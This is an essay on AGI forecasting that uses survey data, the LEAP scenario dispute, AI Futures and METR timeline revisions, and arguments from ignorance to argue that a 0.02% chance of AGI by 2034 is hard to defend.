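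The researchers put the 10% point for occupations at 2037. For tasks, a constant yearly chance with a median of 2047 would give about 33% by 2037. So asking about "tasks" rather than "occupations" can change a probability by a factor of three, even for a fixed date ten or fifteen years away. AI Impacts' earlier survey found that answers also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability, so a probability calculated from a forecaster's median year may differ from the one the forecaster would have given if asked directly.

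These effects are large, but they don't help to justify 0.02%, because even the lower of the two answers for 2037 is 500 times that number. A reader who thinks such surveys are worthless can ignore them, but then can't cite their late medians to support a tiny probability.

### The dispute over three scenarios

In November 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum began arguing about an earlier question to the LEAP panel. The institute had described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, book a family holiday, and load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes every software engineer, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

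Critics objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious, and that people who expected less progress had no option to choose. Connacher Murphy of the institute replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so the slow one also covered anything slower. He agreed that the report should have made this clear. Murphy is right about the logic, but calling a demanding scenario "slow" could still have led panelists to treat it as a minimum. Only a test with different scenarios could show whether it did.

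The other, more serious objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. A candidate who expects 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress should answer 23%, but so should someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and otherwise expects no one to. Murphy defended the method because the institute can score forecasts against the panel's later vote and reward accuracy. But one of the forecasters admitted that he had misread the question, and the institute then changed its wording to say that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Notes on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the same correction there and credit a forum user called titotal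 with a full explanation of the error.

The 23% is therefore not the experts' probability of AGI by 2030, but it is still hard to reconcile with a near-zero probability of rapid progress. An expert who accepted the 23% but gave rapid progress a 0.02% probability would have to expect nearly a quarter of a panel of specialists to misjudge, in 2030, what had just happened.

### A forecast that moved three years in three months

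The shortest forecasts in the table have changed often. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed part of this change. Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's measurements showed faster growth and partly because a new AI model had impressed him. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the dates were only slightly earlier by August.

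On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have, working alone, than the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

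Their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR's report was four times as likely with a real speed-up as without one, someone who fully trusted the 4% should have raised it only to about 14%. Lifland and colleagues instead accepted METR's estimate and began looking for what was wrong with their model. This is another case of model error, in a forecast by people who expect AGI soon and had worked on little else for years.

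Outsiders can't check the evidence behind these revisions. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed with critics that the debate needs far more and better concrete evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revisions were in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

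Other data from inside the companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that tests favour neat tasks with clear answers, while real research is messy. He reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had predicted in their charts. He had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both accounts could be accurate.

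The group's 35% to 65% assumes no deliberate slowdown. If there is a 30% chance that companies or governments delay such AI beyond 2027, the estimate falls to about 25% to 45%. Naam's evidence is a good reason to go lower still. But we can't tell from slow growth in the length of real tasks AI can complete whether the right number for the next few years is 5% or 0.02%.

### If nobody can predict discoveries

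The physicist David Deutsch argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say what a future theory contains would already have the theory. If AGI depends on discoveries that nobody has made, it seems to follow that forecasts of AGI are empty. Bouchard says something similar about teaching AI to learn from video. She says that "we have no idea when it will be solved", without claiming to know that researchers are unlikely to solve it within seven years. She adds that she wouldn't have objected if people had said the same about AGI.

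Deutsch's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery but much less so about its date. AI Impacts estimated that famous mathematical conjectures are resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, without knowing how to prove any of them. AGI may not resemble a conjecture, but such an estimate still gives some information about when it might arrive.

If the argument does cover dates, however, it counts against Bouchard's number as much as anyone's, since giving AGI a 0.02% chance by 2034 means being 99.98% sure that nobody will make the necessary discoveries in the next eight years. Someone who had no idea when AGI would arrive would spread their probability widely. Spreading it evenly over the next thousand years gives 0.8% by 2034, which is forty times Bouchard's ceiling. Getting 0.02% would require spreading it over 40,000 years. Someone who can't tell whether the wait is closer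 to one year, ten, a hundred or a thousand might instead treat the ranges of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 years as equally likely, which gives about 30% by 2034.

The choice between these is arbitrary, as were the choices of starting date and unit of time in Laplace's rule. So a forecaster reasoning from ignorance alone has no basis for choosing between 1% and 30%, but would need some definite belief about AI to reach 0.02%.

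### The best case for a tiny number

Bouchard does have definite beliefs, chiefly about how slowly current systems learn. Her main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game *StarCraft II* after the equivalent of 60,000 years of playing against itself. By her deliberately high estimate, a professional needs 23 years, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Companies have already scaled up language models' reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. She cites Toby Ord's calculation that scaling it up by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. For some skills, such as psychotherapy, there are hardly any recordings for a system to learn from.

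These are reasons to think that enlarging current systems won't produce AGI. To reach 0.02%, she must also show that nobody will find a better method in time, and her list of six unsolved problems is the strongest argument for that. If researchers have a 24% chance of solving each problem by 2034, and the problems are independent, the chance that they solve all six is 0.02%. A sceptic can therefore reach a tiny probability without an extreme opinion about any one problem.

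However, the six problems are probably not independent. Data efficiency, generalization and continual learning are closely related, and a method that solved one would probably help with the others. If solving the first problem raised the chance of solving each of the other five to 60%, the chance of solving all six would be 1.9%, almost a hundred times the estimate that assumes independence. AI that speeds up research in general would link the problems even more closely. The estimate also assumes that AGI requires solving all six, which is more plausible under Bouchard's strict definition than under one that only requires AI to do most office work.

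Some of her evidence is also out of date. AlphaStar dates from 2019. In November 2025 Bouchard asked why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. In October 2026 OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and success in mathematics doesn't show that a system can learn a new job from a few examples. But a sceptic who relied on the absence of new ideas should now give a higher probability than a year ago.

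### Broad on purpose

Some forecasters recommend a broad distribution, with meaningful probability on both the next few years and dates after 2050, partly because experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who adopts one expert's distribution therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty, unless they have good reason to think that this expert is right and the others are wrong.

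Forecasters' own revisions are another reason to spread the probability over a wider range of dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. If a single report can move a specialist's median by three years, a curve only a few years wide is too narrow.

A probability as low as 0.02% is difficult to reconcile with a broad distribution. Someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the AI Futures group is right should put the probability before 2028 at 0.35% or more, since the group's lowest figure is 35%. To stay below 0.02%, they could give the group at most about a 1 in 1,750 chance of being right.

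A sceptic can fairly object that enthusiasts shouldn't be able to raise everyone's probabilities by being confident. The people with the shortest forecasts belong to a small circle and have all reacted to the same METR report, so it would be a mistake to count them as many independent experts. But their record is better than that of enthusiasts in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

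A forecaster can spread probability over a wide range of dates and still define AGI strictly. For example, they could give AI that automates office work a 20% chance by 2034 but think that only one such system in twenty would learn from as few examples as a person does. Their probability for AGI in Bouchard's sense would then be 1%, which is fifty times her ceiling.
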